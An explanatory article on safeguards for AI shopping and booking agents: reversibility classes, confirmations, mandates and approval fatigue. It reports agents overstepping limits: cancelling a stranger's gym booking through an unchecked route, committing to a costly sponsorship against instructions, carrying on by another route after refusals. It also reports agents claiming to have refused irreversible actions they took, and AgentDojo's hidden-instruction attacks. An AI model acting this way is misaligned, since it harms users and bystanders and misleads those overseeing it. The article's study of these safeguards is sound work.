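# Safeguards for AI agents that place, change or refill orders

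## What can go wrong when an AI agent handles an order?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as a shop's checkout or a clinic's prescribing system. People use agents to buy groceries, move bookings, trade shares and, in a few pilot schemes, renew prescriptions. These tasks end in an order, a request that commits someone to supply, trade, book or dispense something. An agent may send an order while its user is asleep, and some orders are hard to reverse. Developers, shops and payment companies have therefore built ways to check an order before it goes out, block it, or reverse it afterwards.

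A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as add two of a specific item to a cart. Software around the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to decide its next step. Most tool calls on a shopping errand are harmless, because searching a catalogue or filling a cart doesn't commit anyone to anything. Sending the order does create a commitment, and sometimes a plain message to another person does too.

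Agents still place very few orders. In the week of Halloween 2026, Uber counted four rides and 500 meal orders from agents, out of about 320 million trips and orders, according to *Uber Eats* (2026) in the German retail publication etailment. DoorDash, an American delivery company that averaged three million deliveries a day in 2025, had received a few hundred orders from outside agents in all, etailment's *DoorDash* (2026) reports. Agents are slightly more established in online retail, where about 8% of shoppers have let one buy something for them, according to figures from the software company Salesforce in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. Agent orders are growing fast from this low base. The fraud-prevention company Forter saw 115 times as many over the Thanksgiving weekend as a year earlier, though Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, put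 agents' share of purchases well below 1%. Both figures come from CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*.

### From instruction to delivery

Suppose someone writes to an agent, "Get me a loaf of bread, gluten-free, and two cartons of oat milk. Keep it cheap." This is the instruction, which is what the person with authority over the order asked for, in their own words. The agent turns it into a restatement, its own version of the instruction, and builds the order from that. The restatement might be a shopping list with a quantity for each item and a rule for choosing between brands. The user may never see it. The agent also has to add details to the restatement that people don't spell out, such as which shop to use, what size of carton to buy and what counts as cheap.

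Next comes the draft, a full cart that nobody has submitted yet. DoorDash's own ordering agent assembles a grocery cart in under two minutes, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). Submission then sends the order to the shop, with an address and a means of payment. Fox Business' *DoorDash unveils ChatGPT grocery app one week after Instacart debut* describes the grocery app that DoorDash launched inside ChatGPT in December 2025, in which ChatGPT turned recipes into a list and the user then opened the cart in DoorDash's app and submitted the order.

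At acceptance, the shop's system confirms the order and usually charges the card or reserves the money. The shop now has obligations too. Fulfilment is the physical work that follows. As PYMNTS describes it, someone has to check what is in stock, route the order to the right merchant, pack the bag correctly and sort out any delivery that went to the wrong doorman. This stage can introduce mistakes that have nothing to do with the agent.

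Each kind of safeguard acts at its own point along this path.

| Safeguard | What it is | Where it acts on the grocery order |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A digitally signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay for | The user signs it with the instruction; the shop or payment company tests the order against it at submission or acceptance |
| Independent check | A test by a rule, model or person that does not rely on the agent's own account | On the restatement or the draft |
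| Sorting by reversibility | A rule that picks out orders that are hard to take back | On the draft, before anyone decides how closely to check it |
| Escalation | Stopping and handing the case to a qualified person | At any point before submission |
| Confirmation | A pause in which a person must approve the specific order | Between draft and submission |
| Rollback | Returning a system to its state before the action | After acceptance, while the shop can still drop the order |
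| Compensation | A second action, such as a refund, that offsets the first without erasing it | After acceptance, and often the only remedy after fulfilment |

Several of these safeguards are already on the market. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13, 2026 for its personal agents, lets users review the items and total cost, then confirm the purchase with a face scan or fingerprint, according to The Indian Express. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending in advance at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). If an agent still makes an error, American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from the resulting charges, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*.

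OpenAI also plans to let users pre-approve purchases within limits they set, so they would make their decision when they instruct the agent rather than when it submits the order. Most people do not seem keen on that yet. In a survey by the identity-software company Okta, cited by Digiday, only 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase that they hadn't reviewed first.

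### Placing, changing, refilling and cancelling

Placing an order creates a new commitment, and every detail has to come from the user's instruction or the agent's guesses. When changing an order, the agent also has to work out what to leave as it is. A user who asks for a different loaf of bread expects the milk, address and delivery time to stay the same, and will not think to mention them. Some booking systems handle a change by cancelling the original booking and then making a new one, so if the new booking fails, the user loses their original seat.

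A refill repeats an earlier order. The instruction can be as short as "same as last week", with the agent taking the details from a record. The order can go wrong if that record is out of date, for example because the customer's doctor has ruled out gluten since the last delivery. The equivalent for medicines is a renewal, which is a new authorization for a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. Utah's documents on its prescription pilots also call this a refill.

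Cancelling an order gives something up, perhaps a cheap fare or a place in a queue, and someone else may take it within seconds. This risk is easy to overlook because cancelling also ends a commitment and may bring a refund.

### Execution errors and altered intent

In an execution error, the order sent does not match the agent's restatement. For example, the agent restates an order for oat milk as "two cartons", but twenty arrive. Pack size alone can cause this. If the shop sells the milk in cases of ten, a tool call with the quantity set to two orders twenty cartons.

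For the bread, the instruction is to buy a loaf that is gluten-free and cheap, but the gluten-free loaf costs twice as much as the ordinary one. When the agent restates the instruction, it makes low price a requirement and "gluten-free" only a preference. It then orders the ordinary loaf, which matches the restatement. This is altered intent, because the restatement, and therefore the order, does not match the instruction.

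The distinction determines what a check has to look at. Comparing the order with the restatement catches the twenty cartons but misses the wheat loaf, because the restatement and the order agree. That error shows up only when the order is compared with the user's own words. A spending limit can miss it too. A $50 cap would stop the twenty cartons, which cost $80 at $4 each, but not the wrong loaf, which is cheaper than the right one.

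The two faults can lead to the same wrong delivery. A wheat loaf may arrive because the restatement demoted "gluten-free" or because the agent picked the wrong item number, and it is hard to tell which without a record of the restatement. People giving real instructions also leave out conditions they would think absurd to mention, so it isn't always clear whether an agent has filled a gap or altered the intent. Two incidents from 2026 are borderline cases.

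### The gym waitlist

On August 10, 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported what may be the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells ABC's story in detail. The incident began when Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an AI agent to book him into a popular gym class. He had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act as an agent, and was running it on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent booked the class and also found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

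Andrew was fourth on a gym waitlist and asked an AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that, while testing what it could do, it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, and that Andrew was now third. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The gym's booking software checked a user's identity when a request made a reservation or joined a waitlist, and rejected requests to do either for someone else, but it didn't check identity for cancellations.

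The stranger could rejoin, but only at the back of the list. Someone at the gym could perhaps have repaired the list by hand, though nobody appears to have told the person what had happened. Andrew then had the agent email the software company about the flaw. The agent asked him to approve the draft before sending it, which it had not done before making the cancellation.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) put the removal after Andrew's question, while The Next Web puts the first cancellation before it. If the question came first, this is a fairly clear case of altered intent. Andrew asked whether something was possible, and the agent took the question as permission to do it, using a method that alarmed him when he heard of it. The tool call worked perfectly. If the removal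 came first, it didn't correspond to any instruction.

According to The Next Web, the security researcher Florian Roth thinks it is misleading to talk of a runaway agent, because Andrew asked to move up the queue when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so. That seems a bit harsh, since people ask receptionists the same thing and expect to be told no. A better reason for caution is that the story rests largely on Andrew's account and the agent's messages to him, because the booking company would not discuss the matter with ABC.

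Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published a notice the day after ABC's report. ASD (2026) linked the removal to specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intent. It advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

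In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, the journalist Graham Barlow proposes a remedy that acts earlier, at the instruction. He adds a line to every prompt telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user, to leave other people's bookings alone and to take no irreversible action without asking. The line is easy to add and covers what happened here, but an agent may misread it or weigh it against the rest of the prompt, and Barlow does not expect it to solve the wider problem. An ownership check on cancellations in the gym's software would have stopped the call however the agent interpreted its instructions.

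### The Davos sponsorship

The second incident involved no software flaw. One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. According to the Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, the agent searched for people connected with the event while Heyneman slept, texted them, and secured a slot after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. In return, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, against his original instructions.

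Heyneman could not pay. When he told the organizers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend. He seems to have got out of the sponsorship, but the promise had already reached the organizers.

This also looks like altered intent, since the agent seems to have sought a slot at any cost rather than one on Heyneman's terms. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Both explanations may be true. If Heyneman's prompt asked for a slot but ruled out prices this high, and every available slot was priced this high, no order could satisfy it. The agent should have stopped and asked him.

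The order was also unusual because it involved no cart and apparently no checkout. The agent accepted terms in a conversation, so a cap on card spending would not have stopped it. In The Star, Lee advises letting an agent draft any number of emails but preventing it from sending any without checking with the user first. Applied to text messages, that rule would have held the sponsorship deal until Heyneman woke up, though a businessman in Switzerland would have had to wait a few hours.

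## How can a system tell which orders are hard to reverse?

The gym's booking software let Andrew's agent cancel a stranger's reservation but gave it no way to restore the booking. Permission to use a tool doesn't show whether anyone can repair the damage from a mistaken call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also points out that an agent working for a shop or an airline can follow company policy and still leave the customer without recourse. For example, an airline's agent could book a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday.

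If a system can identify hard-to-reverse tool calls in advance, it can save its closest checks for them, and there may not be many. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering. Agents that place orders make a different mix of calls. If a shopping errand takes twenty tool calls and the last one places a non-refundable order, 5% of the calls are irreversible.

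Letting the agent sort calls by its own judgment has not worked well so far, though it is the simplest method. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models held back when they should not act. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Newer models may do better, but there is a good case for a sorting method that doesn't depend on the agent.

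### Restoration and compensation

People use "undo" to mean either restoration or compensation. Restoration brings back the earlier state, as when an agent removes milk it has just added to a cart. Compensation leaves the user in an acceptable state that differs from the original, as when a traveller cancels a flight but has to pay a fee.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) base a theory of agents on the difference between compensable and irreversible actions. They count a booked ticket as compensable if the user can cancel it for a fee, and a settled payment as irreversible. If the user changes their mind after a compensable action, someone has to bear the cost of compensating for it. After an irreversible one, the agent can no longer fully meet the new request. A better model cannot remove either limit, because both come from the tools and not from the agent's planning.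 Zhai and colleagues trace the idea to the saga, a 1987 database design that splits a long transaction into steps and gives each step a compensating action.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes compensation as a separate operation that has its own permissions, can itself fail, and may not reverse every outside consequence. For example, a refund may need a manager's approval, and it won't bring back a cheap fare that has since sold out.

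### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns this distinction into a five-class scale that software can apply to a tool call before it is sent. Each class has a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
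| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would suffice, as with a disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without explicit authorization |

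R1 is the hardest to meet because it requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. First, a complete record of the earlier state must exist. Second, the principal (the person or system whose powers are in question) must already be able to restore that state without help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A shop's order history meets at most the first condition, since it shows customers what they cancelled but doesn't let them reopen the order.

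Under the condition about outsiders, any message an agent deliberately sends to someone else is R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. That would cover the texts in which Heyneman's agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception when a change merely triggers a notification, and classify only the change. They admit that this boundary is unclear. The boundary matters for shopping because almost every order triggers a confirmation email.

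### Six actions as a worked example

The ratings below apply Waghmare and Sufi's criteria to six actions as an illustration, and do not come from their paper. They rely on assumptions about the shop, carrier, pharmacy and broker that a real system would have to check.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a catalogue | R0 | The search changes no cart, order or account |
| Filling a cart | R1 | The user can empty it again, assuming that the cart doesn't hold stock back from other customers |
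| Placing an order with a free cancellation window | R2 | Cancelling costs nothing, but the shop has received the order and may have charged the card |
| Changing the address after dispatch | R3 | The parcel is on its way, and someone at the carrier would have to redirect it again |
| Renewing a medicine that the patient has already collected | R4 | A clinician can withdraw the authorization, but nobody can take back doses the patient has swallowed |
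| Selling shares at market price | R4 | The user can buy the shares back only at the price the market then asks, so nobody knows the cost in advance |

The shares are the most debatable case. Someone could argue for R3 because a buyer with enough money can always get the shares back. The agent has to stop and ask either way.

Most of these classifications change over time. The order is R2 while the cancellation window is open. After that, the shop may accept a return for a fixed fee (still R2) or require a member of staff to review it (R3), though it is unlikely to take back food such as bread. The renewal is R3 until the patient collects the medicine, because a pharmacist can still stop it. A system has to choose the class before it sends the order, but the user needs the remedy when they notice the mistake. For example, a 30-minute cancellation window is little use to someone who instructs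 an agent at midnight and reads the receipt at breakfast.

The class also depends on who can reverse the action. For Andrew, the waitlist cancellation was R3 because any repair was up to the gym's staff. For an agent that the gym ran and allowed to reorder the list, it might have been R1, at least until someone else took the place.

These classes don't measure how bad a mistake would be. A $4,000 sofa with free cancellation is R2, while a non-refundable one-dollar song is R4. Waghmare and Sufi say that a compensable action can still cause serious harm, and that a system needs separate limits on severity. The class also doesn't show whether an order is right. The wheat loaf and the gluten-free loaf get the same class, so a system can use the classes to decide which orders to check closely, but it needs another way to check them.

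### From a tool call to a class

Calls to the same tool can belong in different classes. An ordering tool might show a preview when one setting is on and charge the card when it is off. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool a base class that reflects its broadest effect and an ordered list of rules about the call's arguments, the details the agent fills in. The first matching rule decides the class. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class applies.

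A rule that lowers a call's class has to match a specific safe form, because finding nothing alarming is not enough. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of database commands that begin with SELECT, which normally just read data, though some call a function that writes it. When a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. A tool the system has no information about gets R4, so the agent has to ask before using it.

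The system's operator can override a class if they record a reason. Saving a copy of a file before editing it can lower the edit to R1, but the call returns to its original class if the copy fails. A saved copy can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure, so this method doesn't work for most orders.

The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested requires approval for classes R2 and above and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions. It gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules but not that the rules are correct.

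### The hints that tools already carry

Many tools come with labels of their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI models to tools, and since March 2025 it has let the supplier of a tool attach four hints about the tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them in a blog post:

- *Read-only*: the tool changes nothing.
- *Destructive*: its changes can overwrite or delete, and do not just add something.
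- *Idempotent*: repeating the same call is safe.
- *Open-world*: the tool deals with outside parties.

If a supplier gives no hints, the agent's software should assume that the tool can change things, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outsiders. Many suppliers leave the hints out, and agent software varies in how strictly it applies these cautious defaults. Suppliers can also lie, so the standard requires software to distrust hints from sources it has no reason to trust.

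Even accurate hints are a poor guide to orders, because none of the four covers whether an action can be reversed. A grocery shop could reasonably describe its checkout as non-destructive, since an order adds a record and deletes nothing, and as closed-world, since it affects only the shop's own systems. Waghmare and Sufi assign that combination to class R1, so the agent could buy without asking. They assign no combination of hints to R2, the class a cancellable order belongs in.

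The hints are also fixed, so they can't reflect a cancellation window that closes at noon. *SEP-1862*, by the GitHub user SamMorrowDrums (2025), proposed letting agent software request a hint for the specific call it is about to make. In April 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed the proposal as a draft, and whether hints should change between calls as an open question.

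Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and compared them with the classes implied by the tools' hints, which were usable for 481 tools. The two classes differed for 118 of those 481, about a quarter. If the draft classes are right, the class implied by the hints was too high for 85 tools and too low for 33. An agent relying on the hints would have used 20 tools without the approval that the draft classes required, and asked for approval unnecessarily for 41 others.

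### How reliable are the draft classes?

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the classes with AI help and still call them drafts. They also had a sample of 150 tools reviewed. The reviewer rated 148 and did not rate the other two for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

The reviewer, Sufi, approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the review was not independent. That should have made agreement easy, so a match rate of 51% looks poor. However, the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it leans towards difficult cases and doesn't give an error rate for the whole list.

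Most of the mismatches are in the middle of the scale, where cancellable and returnable orders fall. The review kept 58 of the 68 draft classes at R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 at R1 to R3, including just one of the 31 tools drafted as R1. Part of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might notice the change and who could carry out the recovery.

### Does sorting lead to better questions?

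Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see when each policy would have made the agent stop and ask. Some runs came from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. The rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The researchers mainly compared against a simple read/write rule, which makes the agent ask before any call that changes something.

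The attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link that success to a particular call in 29 of them. Their system would have asked about all 29 calls, compared with 18 under the read/write rule. All 11 extra catches were in runs that involved the workplace chat service Slack. They depend on the system treating a visit to an unapproved web page as R4 after an agent has read any data, because the visit could carry the data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the count dropped to 18. This is decent evidence about data theft, but it has little bearing on orders because the shop and airline runs contained no attacks.

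Over 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times, or about 1.57 times per run each. In the shop and airline runs, the two asked the same number of times, probably because almost everything a shop's agent can change is R2 or above, so asking from R2 upwards amounts to asking before every change. Sorting could still reduce the number of questions if R2 orders within a pre-approved budget went through without one, but the replay did not include such a budget. The replay also could not show how people would have answered, because each recorded run continues past the point where the system would have paused.

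*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has the system look for a way to reverse or compensate for each call before making it. A person first lists which actions reverse or compensate for which others. POLAR checks that list against the current state of the booking or order, so it can account for a deadline that has passed. It then gives the recovery a score between 0 and 1. For compensation, the score is the list-writer's confidence multiplied by one minus the expected loss. For example, a cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the recovery has several steps, its score is that of the weakest step. POLAR blocks any action whose recovery score is below 0.80.

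Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in the three τ²-bench settings. Task-completion scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting, but for only one of the six models in the shop setting. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell there from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of the model's attempts to return delivered goods and 103 of its attempts to exchange them. Customers legitimately ask for returns and exchanges, so a hard-to-reverse order can be what the user wants, and a system that refuses all such orders is not much help in a shop.

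The airline results were better, with gains for four of the six models. But for the model that Kang and colleagues examined more closely, a version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change did about as well as the full version. The benefit may therefore have come from making a weak agent do less, rather than from distinguishing reversible bookings from irreversible ones.

### When restoring the old state does damage

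Classifying an action as R1 means claiming that someone can undo it, and Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these claims. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a person then edited a different paragraph, and the system restored the copy it had saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this erased the person's work along with the agent's mistake. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the person's work. If both edits were on the same line, that method left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

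In a similar case, the agent created a database table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table erased that row too. The database then matched its original state, so a check for only that state would have passed.

A household that shares a grocery cart could run into the same problem. Suppose an agent adds the wrong milk, and then someone else adds nappies. If the agent restores the cart saved before it added the milk, it removes the nappies too. Removing only the milk avoids this, but the system then needs a record of which items the agent added, which a saved copy of the old cart doesn't provide.

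## Does asking the user to confirm prevent wrong orders?

The simplest check on a hard-to-reverse order is to show it to the user and wait for approval. This prevents a wrong order only if the agent stops in time and the user spots the mistake. Developers have made decent progress on getting agents to stop, but getting users to spot mistakes has proved harder, and most tests of this so far have had discouraging results.

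### How a confirmation works

ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every purchase, whatever the price. Once a user has added a card, the agent can find and collect products, but it can't pay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, describes an approval screen that shows the items, the total and the card. After the user passes a face or fingerprint check, Wallet records what they allowed the agent to buy, and the payment network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, asks for a similar check.

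The face scan shows who approved the order, but it doesn't show that this person read it.

The approval also has to apply to the order the shop receives. Suppose the user approves two cartons of oat milk, but the agent then finds that the brand has sold out and substitutes another. A payment token can prevent some of these changes. In Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025, tokens worked only for specific amounts and merchants, according to The Mobile Indian. Such a token blocks a more expensive order but not a substitute at the same price.

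*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. Software outside the agent records the exact action the user reviewed, including the contents and the recipient, and checks again if any of these change before the agent acts. In a grocery order, the new brand of milk would then need a new approval.

A record of the approval also matters if there is a dispute later. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa plans to settle disputes over ChatGPT purchases largely by asking, as it usually does, whether the customer intended to make the purchase and whether the shop processed it correctly. An approval is good evidence of intent, so a user who approves the wrong loaf without reading the request may have a weaker case than one whose agent never asked for approval. Visa is also changing the data it collects to deal with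 cases where the customer and the shop both did their part but something went wrong in between.

OpenAI plans to let users pre-approve limits, which could cover spending, product categories or time periods, according to a company statement in Steele (2026), *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The user would then approve a range of possible orders without seeing any of them, which is closer to signing a mandate than to confirming an order.

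### Deciding when to ask

Wallet can ask the user to confirm every payment because software easily recognizes one. An agent that clicks through websites has more difficulty recognizing a purchase, since the same kind of click can put milk in a cart or buy it.

One approach is to train the model to ask for confirmation. OpenAI did this with Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025 that worked through screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports the test results, now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included a wrong item in a food delivery and a medication reminder set for the wrong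 date.

OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%.

That estimate looks optimistic because it seems to count every question as a prevented mistake, whether or not the user would have noticed anything wrong. The 92% is flawed in a different way, because it reflects the questions the model failed to ask but not the ones it asked needlessly. A model that stopped to ask before every click would score 100%, even though it would frustrate its user.

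Operator had two stricter safeguards for riskier tasks. It refused some, including banking transactions and share trades. On certain sites, such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user left the page or became inactive. Watch mode keeps a person nearby but removes much of the reason for using an agent. Later in 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool in ChatGPT agent and said it had expanded on Operator's controls.

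Developers can also put the confirmation rule in the agent's prompt. *Morae* (2025) reproduces a prompt that instructs an agent to ask the user to confirm before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before adding items to a cart. A prompt is easy to change, but this approach still relies on the agent to recognize the final step.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental agent built by Microsoft researchers. A separate component called ActionGuard checks each action before the agent takes it and helps decide whether to ask the user for approval. A developer labels every type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so ActionGuard asks the user. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent proceeds without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second AI model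 with its own instructions examines the specific click and decides whether the user has to approve it. Nearly every important step in an online shop is a click, so the second model decides whether the user must approve most of those steps.

Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use the system for tasks that included ordering a pizza. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no. That seems sensible for shopping, because someone who sees the wrong loaf in their cart wants to replace only the loaf.

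*SEAM* (2026) tested asking the agent, rather than the user, to confirm. It replayed recorded booking runs up to the review page, where the next click would commit the user. The agent then either carried on or first had to answer whether to submit or stop. The question lowered the rate of harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points and the rate of harmless ones by less than 3. But it helped mainly when the decisive fact was on the review page. When the agent had read that fact several steps earlier, in the request email, the question made almost no difference. A gluten-free requirement is this kind of fact, since the user mentions it at the start and a checkout page may not repeat it.

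In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to act as shoppers and decide, in 270 cases, whether an agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. In the most favourable cases, the item suited the shopper, was in stock at a normal price and could be returned. Even then, participants decided against automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments, and in 33 of those 37 they wanted the agent to confirm first.

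The 16 AI models in the same study were much more likely to buy. When told just to buy the best match, they held off on buying only 17% of final-sale clothes and 10% of non-refundable hotel rooms. The last section's classes would single out these orders, so a fixed rule on reversibility looks safer here than the model's own judgment.

If an agent misreads the shopping list on a long errand and asks for confirmation only at checkout, the user has to find the error and wait while the agent redoes the job. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for timing checks that weighs the time each one takes against the time it would save on repairs. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred the model's checks along the way to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. That supports showing the user the list before filling the cart. A final confirmation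 is still necessary for an order that nobody can reverse, because a mistake there does more than waste time.

### The Citigroup basket order

People can click through confirmation screens without catching a wrong order. In a case that involved no AI agent, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares on May 2, 2022, but entered an order for $444 billion. The software showed two pop-ups before sending the order, and the trader clicked through both.

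The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how a trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, and so ordered 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the total value. Because a price feed was down, the software had used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

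The trader then saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of these as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. One soft block concerned the order's total value but gave no figure because of the missing price data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down, then clicked OK on a "Final Trade Confirmation" that showed the value of what remained of the order, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

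| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| What the hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| What the trader then confirmed | $196 billion |
| What the next system rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| What that system suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| What Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

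The trader noticed the error after checking Citigroup's exposure in a separate system, and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it about £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling.

The regulators criticized the pop-up with 711 warnings, but the final confirmation, which was short and showed the right number, failed too. The blocks that the trader couldn't override worked far better. According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk got one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the incident. Such a limit catches an absurdly large order, but it wouldn't stop an order for $58 million of the wrong shares.

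One disaster can't show how often confirmations work. Regulators don't write 33-page notices about traders who read the warning and press cancel.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best data comes from programming, where users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue on its own, because most of the requests are harmless.

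Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval requests with that automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. Shoppers spending their own money probably check more carefully, and a wrong loaf is easier to recognize than a dangerous command. Still, fatigue can't be the whole explanation if five in six people approve a dangerous command early in the session.

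Some users switch off confirmation requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these cases, approval was automatic. In 31, the agent asked for approval but showed only the command, not what it would do to the files (a few cases fall into both groups). The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate how often user review fails.

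Fatigue also makes past approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a run of approvals may reflect habit or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust. A shopping agent that stops asking after 20 quick approvals may therefore be relying on weak evidence of trust. Refusing isn't always effective either, as one practitioner found when an agent carried on by another route after several refusals.

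Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a test much closer to everyday orders. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day that included an airport trip. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of those seven. About a third let the agent add $12 travel insurance, and a similar share let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

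Eighteen questions in about ten minutes would hardly tire anyone. Participants may have approved the extras because they looked useful, and some may have wanted a lounge pass, especially with pretend money. In that case, they changed their minds rather than failed to notice the extras. An agent that keeps offering small extras could still run up a bill this way.

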